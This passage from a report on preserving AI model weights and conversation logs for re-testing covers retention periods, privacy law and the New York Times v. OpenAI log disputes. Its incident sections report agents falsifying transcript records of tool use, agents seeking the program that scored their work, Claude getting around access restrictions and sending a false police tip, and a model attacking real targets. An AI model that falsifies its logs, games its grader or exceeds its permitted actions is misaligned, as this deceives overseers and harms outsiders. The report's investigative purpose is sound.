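before the model has answered a single question. A popular service needs many such copies. Anthropic gives this as the reason for retiring models at all, since the cost and complexity of offering them to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number.

Investigators, however, need a model loaded only for a few days when a question arises. Lowering the upper limit on a failure rate to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and the two servers together produce 1,000 tokens a second, the runs take a little over eight hours and cost about $330. Setting up the old software would probably cost more than that in engineers' time, but these costs arise only for the few models that somebody has reason to investigate.

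The fourth premise is well supported for storing weights. Serving old models is expensive, which is a good reason to retire them but not to delete them.

### Proving that the weights still exist

A company could promise to archive a model, delete it, and never be found out unless somebody asked to run it. Publishing a hash of the file on the day of deployment doesn't prevent this, because the company can keep the short hash and throw the file away. Some advocates of preservation have therefore suggested that companies regularly prove they still have the file, using a method that cryptographers call proof of retrievability. A simple version works like this:

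1. Before archiving the weights, the company adds redundant data, so that it could rebuild the whole file even if a small part of it were lost.
2. It divides the result into numbered blocks, calculates a hash for each, and combines them into a single fingerprint, which it registers with an outside party.
3. Every few months, the outside party picks some block numbers at random.
4. The company answers with a proof, calculated from those blocks, that they match the fingerprint. More elaborate versions of the method reveal nothing about the contents.

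The company can't prepare the answers in advance because it doesn't know which blocks it will have to use. If it has lost a fraction f of the blocks, a check of k blocks chosen at random will expose the loss with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the blocks are missing, checking 460 blocks gives about a 99% chance of detecting the loss. A smaller loss might go undetected, but the redundant data would normally be enough to repair the file. The outside party never receives a copy, so the arrangement creates no new opportunity for theft.

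Such a proof doesn't show that the registered file is the deployed model. A company could register a file full of zeros and keep that. To rule this out, someone independent has to confirm at registration that the file is the deployed model, using the same checks as for a restored system. A company that kept an encrypted file but lost the key would also still pass every check. Keeping a model also doesn't give investigators access to it. OpenAI had kept the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, but METR could not query it.

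The mathematics behind such proofs is well established, but no large AI company is known to publish them. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that its archive is complete.

### Theft, decay and orders to delete

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that some models may be too dangerous to keep. Developers test models before release, but people have often discovered new abilities for months afterwards. If a widely used model turned out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, the company would have to shut it down at once. If the company kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or a related one might copy them out. Haggstrom thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made its promise to preserve weights.

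A reader replied under the article that the company could store such a model offline in a high-security facility, let safety researchers study it there for a while, and set a date for permanent deletion. This answers much of the objection, because an encrypted copy on a disconnected disk is much harder to steal than the deployed model, which the company already had to defend on many networked servers. Some risk remains for as long as the archive exists. An old model usually becomes less attractive to thieves as newer models surpass it, but any instructions it could give for making a biological weapon would still be dangerous.

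The objection is therefore a reason to treat a few models differently, but a weak reason not to archive ordinary chatbots. Extreme cases still present a conflict, because a model that has done something terrible is both the most dangerous to keep and the one investigators most need. Sealed storage for a fixed period, long enough for independent tests, seems better than immediate deletion unless the company cannot secure even one offline copy.

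A more ordinary worry is that the software needed to run the weights will be lost. This includes the code that describes the model's structure, the program that turns text into tokens, and serving software that works on available hardware. Companies change all of these often. In October 2026 Anthropic released a version of its API that no longer accepts the temperature or top-p settings. Earlier versions of the API still accept them for older models, but if Anthropic stops supporting those versions, an investigator could have the right weights and no official way to reproduce the settings from the incident.

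Archiving the serving software with the weights, along with its settings and a note of the hardware, would solve most of this. The GPUs will eventually wear out, but the model's failure rate should be nearly the same on newer ones in most cases, if the software runs on them at all. Experience so far is encouraging but covers only short periods. Opus 3 still worked in 2026, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o soon after removing it, but nobody has yet had to revive a large commercial model after ten years in storage. The sensible precaution is to load each model once a year and test it on a fixed set of prompts. With the two servers from the earlier example, a day of testing would cost about $960 per model. That is more than storing it for a year, so a company with 500 archived models might test only a sample.

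The law sometimes requires companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2022 a settlement with the same agency required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models it had built with data collected illegally from children. These requirements are meant to stop companies from profiting by breaking the law, since a company that deleted only the data would keep most of what it had gained.

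An order like this would destroy evidence if the same model had also harmed people. Whether an exception makes sense depends on why the regulator wants the model deleted. If the aim is to take away the company's profit, a sealed copy held by a court or an independent laboratory does little to undermine that aim, because the company can't use it. If the model has memorised private data, such as children's faces, any copy continues the privacy violation, and the regulator might reasonably insist on deletion. It could still let the parties to existing lawsuits test the model first. They would then have a measured failure rate, but nobody could check it later or run new tests.

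### When anyone can keep a copy

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems. Once a developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and the developer cannot remove them all by retiring the model or breaking a promise to preserve it. Popular models are the least likely to be lost. A little-known variant may exist in only one public library, and it can disappear if its author withdraws it, as happened with the left-pad package on npm.

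The public copy of an open-weight model preserves only what the developer published. Suppose a clinic's chatbot runs on such a model and tells a patient to take twice the safe dose. Anyone can download the model ten years later, but the clinic may have fine-tuned it on its own records, compressed it to 4 bits, written a system prompt and added a filter. Any fine-tuned weights exist only on the servers of the clinic or its host. An investigator who tests the public version could therefore be measuring the failure rate of a different system from the one the patient used.

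The clinic could avoid this fairly easily by recording the hash of the exact file it deployed and keeping its own changes, which often take up little space. LoRA, for example, stores changes to a model in a separate file that is usually a small fraction of the model's size. If the clinic rents the model from a host, it also needs the host to record which weights and software it used, and at what precision. Otherwise, if the host replaced the model, as Together AI did with a Mistral model, the clinic might be unable to tell which model had answered the patient.

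## Conversation logs: what they must contain and what deletion does to the evidence

Even with the clinic's exact model and software, an investigator can't re-test the overdose without the conversation that led to it. The fourth premise, that keeping the original configuration and context is feasible, therefore has to hold for conversation logs as well as weights. Logs are harder to keep because a company may deploy a few dozen sets of weights a year but can handle millions of conversations a day, and it normally deletes many of the records on a schedule.

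### What a log has to contain

A log is complete enough for re-testing if an investigator can use it to give the model exactly the same input and to find the archived configuration that processed it. Ezell and colleagues list the information that helps explain or reconstruct an incident involving an AI agent. The table below arranges their list around re-testing.

| What to keep | Examples | Problem if it is missing |
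|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | System prompt, all user messages, uploaded files | The re-run starts from a different context |
| Retrieved material | Text of web pages and documents as the model received them | The live page may have changed or disappeared |
| Tool results | Replies from other software, program output, error codes | The re-run stalls or diverges at the first tool call |
| Tool state | Contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it | The same action may have a different effect |
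| Personal data used by the system | Stored facts about the user, location, search history | A new account may get different answers |
| Reasoning traces | Text the model wrote before answering | Investigators can't restart the run partway through |
| Outputs | Answers, attempted actions, filter decisions | Nobody can tell which component failed |
| Settings and version | Model version, temperature, random seed | Investigators don't know which system to restore |
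| Metadata | Times, session numbers, component identifiers | Investigators can't match the log to records of system changes |

Ezell and colleagues mark the settings as useful mainly for reconstruction, so a company that keeps logs only to find out what went wrong might leave the settings out.

Each component of an AI system needs its own record. One model may write an answer while a second checks whether it follows the company's rules. If the log contains only the answer that reached the user, investigators can't tell whether the checker approved a bad answer or never received it. As with Grok's prompt, the record should show the final text each model received.

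Logs from agents need to record still more. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, recommends that a report of an attack on an agent also include every occasion on which the agent read or changed its stored memory, and every task that one agent delegated to another. Suppose an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in March, and the agent acts on it in May. A complete May log contains the instruction, which is enough to measure how often the agent obeys it, but only the March log can show how the instruction got into the agent's memory.

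Some of this information never reaches the company. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's computer may depend on which programs the user has installed, and that screenshots of a browser may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. For such agents, investigators may have to guess at part of the environment when they rebuild it, even if the log was carefully kept.

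Storage costs are a minor obstacle for text. Suppose a service handles 50 million conversations a day, and each comes to 10,000 tokens, including everything the model read. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 2 terabytes a day. At the price used earlier for weights, keeping a rolling year of logs would cost

730,000 gigabytes × $0.02 × 12 = $175,200 a year

Images, video and long agent transcripts take up far more space, but a company with that much traffic could still afford to keep most of its text.

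### Why a screenshot isn't enough

Investigators often first hear of a failure through a screenshot. It shows the user's messages and the answers, perhaps with a product name at the top, but almost nothing else listed in the table. An exported chat is longer and easier to search, but it usually has the same gaps because it contains the conversation as the user saw it.

Suppose a screenshot shows a chatbot recommending ten times the normal dose of a painkiller. Months earlier, the chatbot may have stored a note that this user treats horses. It may give the dangerous answer in most runs when the note is present, but anyone who enters the visible question into a new account will get a sensible answer every time and may conclude that the screenshot is fake or the failure was a fluke.

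A screenshot can still lead investigators to the full record. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation number, which OpenAI can use to find the log and its metadata. OpenAI can do this only while the log exists. The user's screenshot is also independent evidence of what the chatbot wrote, in case the company's record is wrong.

A company that uses a model through the API sends the system prompt, messages and tool results from its own software. If it saves every request and reply, it has most of the context, whatever the provider deletes. Its records may still lack anything the provider added, the full reasoning trace and the identity of the server that answered.

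### How long companies keep logs

According to Ezell and colleagues, in August 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and for longer if the law required it. Retention periods vary by company and product. The table combines those figures with other terms that the three companies published in 2025. Companies often revise such terms, so an investigator needs the policy that applied to the conversation under investigation.

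| Type of record | Retention under terms published in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | OpenAI and Anthropic: until the user deletes them. Google: 18 months unless the user chooses otherwise |
| Deleted consumer chats | OpenAI and Anthropic: normally up to 30 days after deletion |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Google: up to 72 hours |
| API requests | OpenAI and Anthropic: 30 days by default. Google: 55 days |
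| Flagged content | Anthropic: up to 2 years |
| Chats used for training or review | Anthropic: up to 5 years if the user allows training. Google: up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read the chat |
| Zero data retention | OpenAI and Anthropic: no storage by default, for approved customers |

How long a consumer chat survives therefore depends mostly on the user, who can keep it for years or delete it the same evening. API logs expire sooner, even though many uses where a failure could do serious harm, such as medical and financial software, run through the API. After the first month or two, there may be no log left unless the deployer kept its own copy.

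The longer retention period for flagged content applies to violations of the company's usage policies, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. It does not cover a patient who asks about a medicine and gets a dangerous answer, because the patient has not violated any policy. Companies will therefore tend to keep better evidence of misuse by users than of mistakes by the model.

Training data may be a poor substitute for a log. Companies often remove names and other identifying details from it, so they may be unable to find the conversation a user complains about. The training copy may also lack the tool results or the settings.

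Under zero data retention, the provider may have nothing to investigate. Ezell and colleagues accept this limitation but suggest that strict rules about which customers qualify could make some incidents, such as misuse, less common. Such rules would do little to prevent errors by the model, so customers with this arrangement have the most reason to keep their own records.

A court can override any of these periods, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats during *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit. Without such an order or a similar legal duty, the evidence lasts only if somebody reports the failure before the period ends.

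### Reports that arrive too late

Suppose logs last 30 days, and the delay between a failure and the report of it follows an exponential distribution with an average of 60 days. In this distribution short delays are the most common, but a few are very long. The share of reported failures that still have a log when the report arrives is

1 − e^(−30/60) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

The company has therefore already deleted the log in 61% of cases. If it kept logs for 55 days, 60% would survive, and if it kept them for only 72 hours, about 5% would. To have a log for 90% of reports, it would need to keep them for

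60 × ln 10 ≈ 138 days

Real delays are probably more uneven than this. Suppose that users notice half of all failures after an average of 10 days and the other half after an average of 110 days, so the overall average is still 60 days. With 30-day retention, logs would survive for 59% of reports, a higher share than in the simpler model, but they would survive for 95% of the quickly noticed failures and only 24% of the slowly noticed ones. An investigator would have far more evidence about chatbots that insult their users than about chatbots that give plausible but wrong tax advice. Extending retention to 138 days would raise the overall figure to 86%, short of the 90% that the simpler model predicts.

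EU law requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that builds up in small steps.

### What users delete

Deletion can also distort the logs that remain. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a failure, and users delete 60% of the failed conversations, perhaps because they find them upsetting or embarrassing, but only 30% of the others. The share of failures among the surviving logs is

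(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.7) = 0.004 / 0.697 ≈ 0.57%

A company that counted failures in its surviving logs would underestimate their frequency by more than 40%, and examining more of those logs would not correct the error.

Deletion could also make the failure rate look too high. If users delete only 10% of failed conversations because they keep the rest as evidence for a complaint, the failure rate in the surviving logs is 1.28%. Retention rules can have a much larger effect. Suppose an automatic filter flags half of all failed conversations and, by mistake, 0.5% of the others, and the company keeps only flagged conversations after the first month. Failures then make up about half of the older logs, although only 1% of the original conversations failed.

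To correct such figures, investigators need to know how likely failed and successful conversations were to survive. In odds (the number of failures for each success), the correction is

true odds = observed odds × (survival rate of successes / survival rate of failures)

In the first example, this means multiplying by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which turns the surviving 0.57% back into 1%. But the surviving logs don't contain the two survival rates. The company may know how many conversations users deleted, but it can't grade them afterwards.

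One solution is to grade a random sample of conversations every day, before users have had much time to delete them, and keep only the totals. The company would then know roughly how common a failure was without storing anyone's words for long. This works only for failures that someone has already thought to look for, because the company can't go back and check deleted conversations for new ones.

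These distortions affect estimates of how common a failure is across all conversations. If one log survives in full, investigators can still run its context 200 times on the restored system and measure the failure rate for that context just as well as if no other logs had been deleted. But they can't re-test contexts whose logs are gone. If users deleted the conversations in which the chatbot behaved worst, the highest measured rate may be far below the highest rate any user faced.

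Companies can partly make up for deleted logs by inventing similar conversations. For a broad defect such as sycophancy, a few hundred invented conversations may do nearly as well as real ones. They are less useful when a failure depends on an unusual detail, because the people who write the test conversations don't know which detail to include.

### What OpenAI's records allowed METR to find out

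Two investigations in 2026 had unusually good records. METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face relied on two main sources. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside a software package cache. Its roughly 1.2 million entries, many of them file fragments, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the models' full reasoning traces.

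Wijk and colleagues had two independent records, so they could measure how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent, but not the action, for another 6. They concluded that the transcripts included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and that much of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments reset.

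OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Checks of the same kind showed that this set contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. METR did not discover that agents had falsified some records until it received the larger set. If OpenAI had deleted the other transcripts, METR could have published a reasonable account of the incident without learning about the falsified records.

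After the agents' heavy use of the package store caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July. The repair was sensible, but it erased every message on an earlier board, which were part of the record of what the agents had been doing. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly reconstruct them in the time available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours, and METR expects larger errors where clock readings are sparse. Storing a timestamp with every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

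About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of tool use. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, or to insert invented output. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Such a transcript may still be accurate for re-testing, because the agent received the false output too. But it doesn't reliably show what happened on the computer, so a company needs a second record that the agent can't alter.

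These records showed what the agents did and, to some extent, why. A review of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 mentioned wanting access to, or information about, the program that scored their work. Another AI model did the classification, and METR didn't have time to check it carefully. Without the reasoning traces, investigators would have had to infer the agents' motives from their commands.

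METR reported no re-runs of the incident and could not have queried the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. It did have something like a repeated test, since more than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack joined in. But the agents had different tasks and were urging each other on, so this figure isn't the failure rate for any single context. It also can't show what an agent would have done alone or with a clearer warning. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

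### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude exploited a flaw in a server, got around access restrictions or submitted forms on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. A log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted more than seven weeks before then.

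The police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam. Their copy confirmed that the tip had arrived and that nobody had forwarded it to detectives. But until Anthropic contacted them, they didn't know an AI model had sent anything, and they could not have learned the model's instructions from the form alone.

Outside researchers have much less evidence, because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. That is a good reason, but without the missing details outsiders cannot rebuild the contexts. Fortune's account of the false tip does not mention a re-run. To measure how often Haiku 4.5 would send such a tip, investigators would need a saved copy of the page and a simulated form, since re-running the model on the real website could send the police more false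 tips.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that the first search in its earlier investigation of its cybersecurity tests, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and so found the attack from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

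Here the records were complete enough for Anthropic to re-run the incidents and change one detail at a time. Anthropic also published a transcript with changes that made it clearer that the targets were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked in it. Other researchers can now give the same text to any model they can access. They should note which safeguards were active, because Anthropic ran the original tests without the filters and monitoring it normally uses for public models. A re-test on the public product could therefore give a lower failure rate.

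The fourth premise is therefore technically well supported for text logs. A company can keep hundreds of millions of transcripts, search them months later and re-run the important ones. The premise is weaker for agents that depend on outside services or a user's own computer, and ordinary retention periods are often too short even when the technology is adequate. Both investigations also drew largely on the companies' own tests and internal use. If the January attack had happened in a customer's API session with 30-day retention, the log would have expired by early March, five months before anyone knew to look for it.

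## Privacy limits on keeping conversations

Keeping every customer's API logs for a year would have saved that evidence, but it would also have meant storing a year of conversations unrelated to any attack. The fifth premise of the argument for preservation is that the benefit outweighs the loss of privacy and the other drawbacks. Storing text is cheap, so the loss of privacy is the main drawback of keeping conversation logs.

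### The case against keeping everything

People confide in chatbots. In a June 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that people discuss household budgets, wedding vows and a loved one's illness, and that businesses enter trade secrets and privileged legal material. OpenAI had an incentive to stress how private such conversations are, because it was fighting an order to keep them, but the examples are believable.

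Deleting conversation logs on time protects people from theft, accidental exposure and legal demands for their data. Thieves can steal whatever a company stores, and sometimes the company leaves it unprotected. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories. Courts, police forces and opponents in a lawsuit can also demand stored conversations. Lawyers for several newspapers have obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a lawsuit that involved hardly any of the users.

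Long retention may also change what people write. OpenAI argues that people use ChatGPT more freely when they control what it keeps. Someone worried about retention might not mention a psychiatric drug they take when asking about a new medicine, and could get a dangerous answer as a result. Retention might therefore cause some failures as well as help investigate them.

Almost none of the stored conversations would ever be evidence. If a service handles 50 million conversations a day and one in a million later matters to an investigation, a year of logs would hold about 18 billion conversations, of which about 18,000 would be useful.

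Each extension of the retention period also saves fewer additional logs than the one before. In the earlier model of late reports, extending retention from 30 to 180 days raises the share of reports with a surviving log from 39% to 95%, and the number of stored conversations from 1.5 billion to 9 billion. Extending it to two years would quadruple the number stored and save logs for at most the remaining 5% of reports. In the second model, where half of all failures take much longer to notice, that last extension raises the share by about 10 percentage points. This is a strong argument against keeping all conversations for years, but a much weaker one against keeping them for six months.

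Deleting conversations doesn't always benefit users. Someone who deleted an upsetting chat the same evening may want it back a month later, after a doctor tells them that the chatbot's advice caused their injury.

### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a chat log linked to an account. Britain has kept a nearly identical version, and Switzerland has a similar law.

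The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its principle of storage limitation allows the company to keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit. A company that wanted to keep logs for re-testing would have to state that purpose and justify the period it chose. Six months would be easier to justify than ten years. The company would also have to leave out data that re-testing doesn't need, such as the user's payment details.

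European law gives extra protection to data about health, religion and sexuality. A company can keep most other data on the basis of its own "legitimate interests" if the user's interests don't outweigh them. To keep health data, it needs a ground from a stricter list, such as explicit consent or a legal claim. No company can reliably pick out the medical conversations from 50 million a day, so this rule is probably the biggest obstacle in Europe to voluntarily keeping every conversation.

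Users can also require a company to delete their data, for example when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. This right to erasure has exceptions, and the most relevant one covers data necessary "for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims".

Suppose a chatbot recommends the same dangerous dose to two patients, and one of them sues. The company may keep that patient's chat to defend itself, even if the patient asks for deletion. It could argue that it also needs the other patient's chat as evidence of how the chatbot answered the same question. But it could hardly use this legal-claims exception to keep everybody's conversations just because somebody may sue one day. The European Data Protection Board wrote in 2018, in guidance on a parallel exception for sending data abroad, that the mere possibility of future proceedings is not enough.

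The GDPR also lets a user require a company to keep a chat that the company no longer needs but the user needs for a legal claim. This works only if the user asks before the company deletes the chat.

Another exception covers data that EU or national law obliges a company to keep. An order from an American court doesn't count, but European legislators could create such a duty for AI logs if they kept it narrow. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, partly because it covered people with no link to any crime. Those records listed who had contacted whom, without the content, so a law that required companies to keep the full text of everyone's conversations would intrude much further.

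### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

*The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-documented conflict so far between preserving evidence and protecting chatbot users' privacy. Although the case is about copying rather than dangerous answers, both sides have had to argue in detail about what logs can prove and the drawbacks of keeping them. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case is now grouped with similar ones before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The main question is whether OpenAI could lawfully train its models on copyrighted articles and books. The news publishers also claim that ChatGPT gives its users copies of their articles, and the conversation logs contain the most direct evidence for or against this claim.

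In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told the court whether it would. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025).

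According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most use of the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

OpenAI objected that the publishers were guessing that people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying and then delete the chats to hide it. It said the publishers had no evidence of either and had admitted that an ordinary user doesn't use ChatGPT this way. It had also offered them a sample from the tens of billions of conversations it already kept. OpenAI added that complying would take months of engineering and force it to break its promises to users. According to MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*, the publishers answered that a company already storing tens of billions of conversations was overstating the difficulty, and that OpenAI had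 already destroyed logs that would have been primary evidence.

On 16 May, Wang refused to reconsider. In a second *Order* (Wang, 2025), the judge recalled a hypothetical from January in which a user gets *Times* articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. Enough deletions of this kind would bias any sample of the surviving chats. Neither side had shown whether the deleted chats differed from the others, so Wang asked both to propose a way to find out. OpenAI later searched logs still in its 30-day storage as part of a court-ordered sampling exercise, but the result is blacked out in the public version of the filing that describes the search.

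The broad duty lasted 19 weeks. On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and new logs from certain listed accounts. The agreement excluded conversations from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK, for which the original order had made no exception. OpenAI said it would store the remaining data, from April to September 2025, in a system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

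For those 19 weeks, people who deleted a chat could not rely on OpenAI's usual promise to erase it within 30 days. Wang's question about bias was still a good one, and the court could not have answered it once OpenAI had deleted the chats. Keeping a random sample of the chats due for deletion might have been enough to answer it, with far less loss of privacy.

### The 20 million and 88 million conversations

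The two sides then fought over which of the surviving logs OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers had first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but settled for OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from these, but in October 2025 it declined to hand over the whole set. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that OpenAI instead offered to search the set and produce the conversations that involved the publishers.

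On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. In its *Memorandum of Law* of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the claims about ChatGPT's answers, and said the publishers conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. In a letter, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext. Anthropic had offered 5 million unfiltered prompts and answers in another copyright case, but OpenAI (2025) argued that this set no precedent, because Anthropic had volunteered them and no judge had ruled on the point.

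The publishers had a good reason to want the irrelevant conversations. They needed the total number of conversations to calculate how often ChatGPT copies articles, and they needed a way to check what OpenAI's search had missed. An investigator who receives only the failures that a company's own software has found can't do either.

In December Wang again rejected OpenAI's objections, finding that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users once the data was de-identified and covered by a protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported the decision. Stein upheld it on 5 January 2026, giving the users' privacy interest less weight than that of people in an earlier wiretapping case because the users had voluntarily sent their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.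 By that reasoning, users who deleted a chat have a stronger claim to privacy, since a company that still holds the chat under a court order isn't keeping it in the normal course of business.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later filings often mention 78 million instead. The two figures almost certainly cover overlapping material, because the publishers' filings refer to one set of 78 million de-identified conversations and another of 10 million, which add up to 88 million. Neither set includes conversations in which ChatGPT fetched text from the web. Only the 20 million sample and one later production include them, so the 88 million logs can't replace that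 sample for examining that kind of copying.

### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of this evidence. They allege that OpenAI:

- deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations and nearly all its API logs after the lawsuit began, and went on deleting after the order of May 2025;
- lost more than a million of the conversations chosen for the 20 million sample and replaced them with others, then replaced a further 731,402 because of a processing error;
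- first delivered the sample with over 19 billion redactions;
- told the court that it couldn't search its logs for the publishers' articles, although it had tools for doing so and already held the 78 million de-identified conversations.

These claims come from the publishers, and OpenAI disputes their sanctions motion. In its August reply, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also argued that the motion mischaracterises events and relies on routine practices in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Hendrix's *Friends of the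 Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reported that the fair use question was also still open in November.

The complaint about redactions has some support from the judge, Wang, who called the first version of the sample "unusable", according to a hearing transcript quoted in the motion. Across the 15.4 million logs that Wang mentioned, 19 billion redactions would average more than 1,200 per log. OpenAI said it had used an AI redaction tool with added layers, and in January 2026 it delivered a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say that even this version hides some of their names and web domains, which they need to search for their articles.

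In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its own expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, with a Wilson interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 with verbatim copying, so one side can cite the low rate and the other the large count.

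The alleged replacements affect this estimate less than one might expect from their number. The million lost conversations would have doubled the count only if they contained verbatim copying about 20 times as often as the rest. That could have happened if users chose to delete exactly those chats, but there is no public evidence that they did. A larger uncertainty is that the sample came only from conversations OpenAI still had, so it excluded all those that users had deleted earlier.

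### Ways to keep less

Much of the dispute was about whether to keep every deleted chat or none. Companies could preserve evidence in several narrower ways, which have quite different effects on re-testing.

| Method | Privacy gain | Effect on re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold after a report | All other logs expire as usual | Full context, but only for failures reported in time |
| Random sample | The company keeps a small share of conversations | Shows how common a failure is, but usually misses any given incident |
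| De-identification | Readers can't easily tell who wrote the text | May change the failure rate |
| Encryption with controlled release | Nobody can read a log without approval | None, as long as the keys survive |
| Copies held by users | The company doesn't need to keep the text | Depends on whether users keep complete copies |
| Tests inside the provider's systems | Outsiders see results, not conversations | Exact context and system, but investigators depend on the provider |

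Holding logs only after someone reports a failure does the least harm to privacy, and every company should be able to do it. A hold can't recover a log that expired before the report arrived, but the company can extend the hold to similar conversations it still has. If a patient reports an overdose recommendation, for example, the company could also hold the last 30 days of chats about the same drug, some of which may contain the same mistake.

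A random sample works best for common failures. If a company keeps one conversation in 1,000, the chance that it has kept a particular patient's chat is 0.1%. But if the same defect has caused 3,000 failures, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

Investigators could then re-run that conversation on the restored system, even though it isn't the one that led to the complaint.

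#### Removing names and numbers

De-identification is the riskiest method for re-testing because it changes the model's input. Suppose a father writes that his daughter Mia is three and weighs 14 kilograms, and asks how much of a fever medicine to give. The chatbot multiplies the weight by the wrong number and recommends twice the safe dose. Redaction software then replaces the name, age and weight with blanks. When investigators run the redacted prompt 200 times, the chatbot asks for the child's weight every time. They find no failures and conclude that the failure rate is at most 1.5%, though the chatbot may give a wrong dose in most runs of the original prompt.

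Replacing "Mia" with "Anna" and keeping the numbers would probably have done no harm, since names mattered much less than numbers in the earlier tests with templated questions. But changing a name can matter, because a model may infer someone's sex or ethnic background from it. The safe procedure is to run both versions on the live system before deleting the original. The company can keep the edited version if the failure rates agree within a margin chosen beforehand. A larger difference means that one of the removed details matters.

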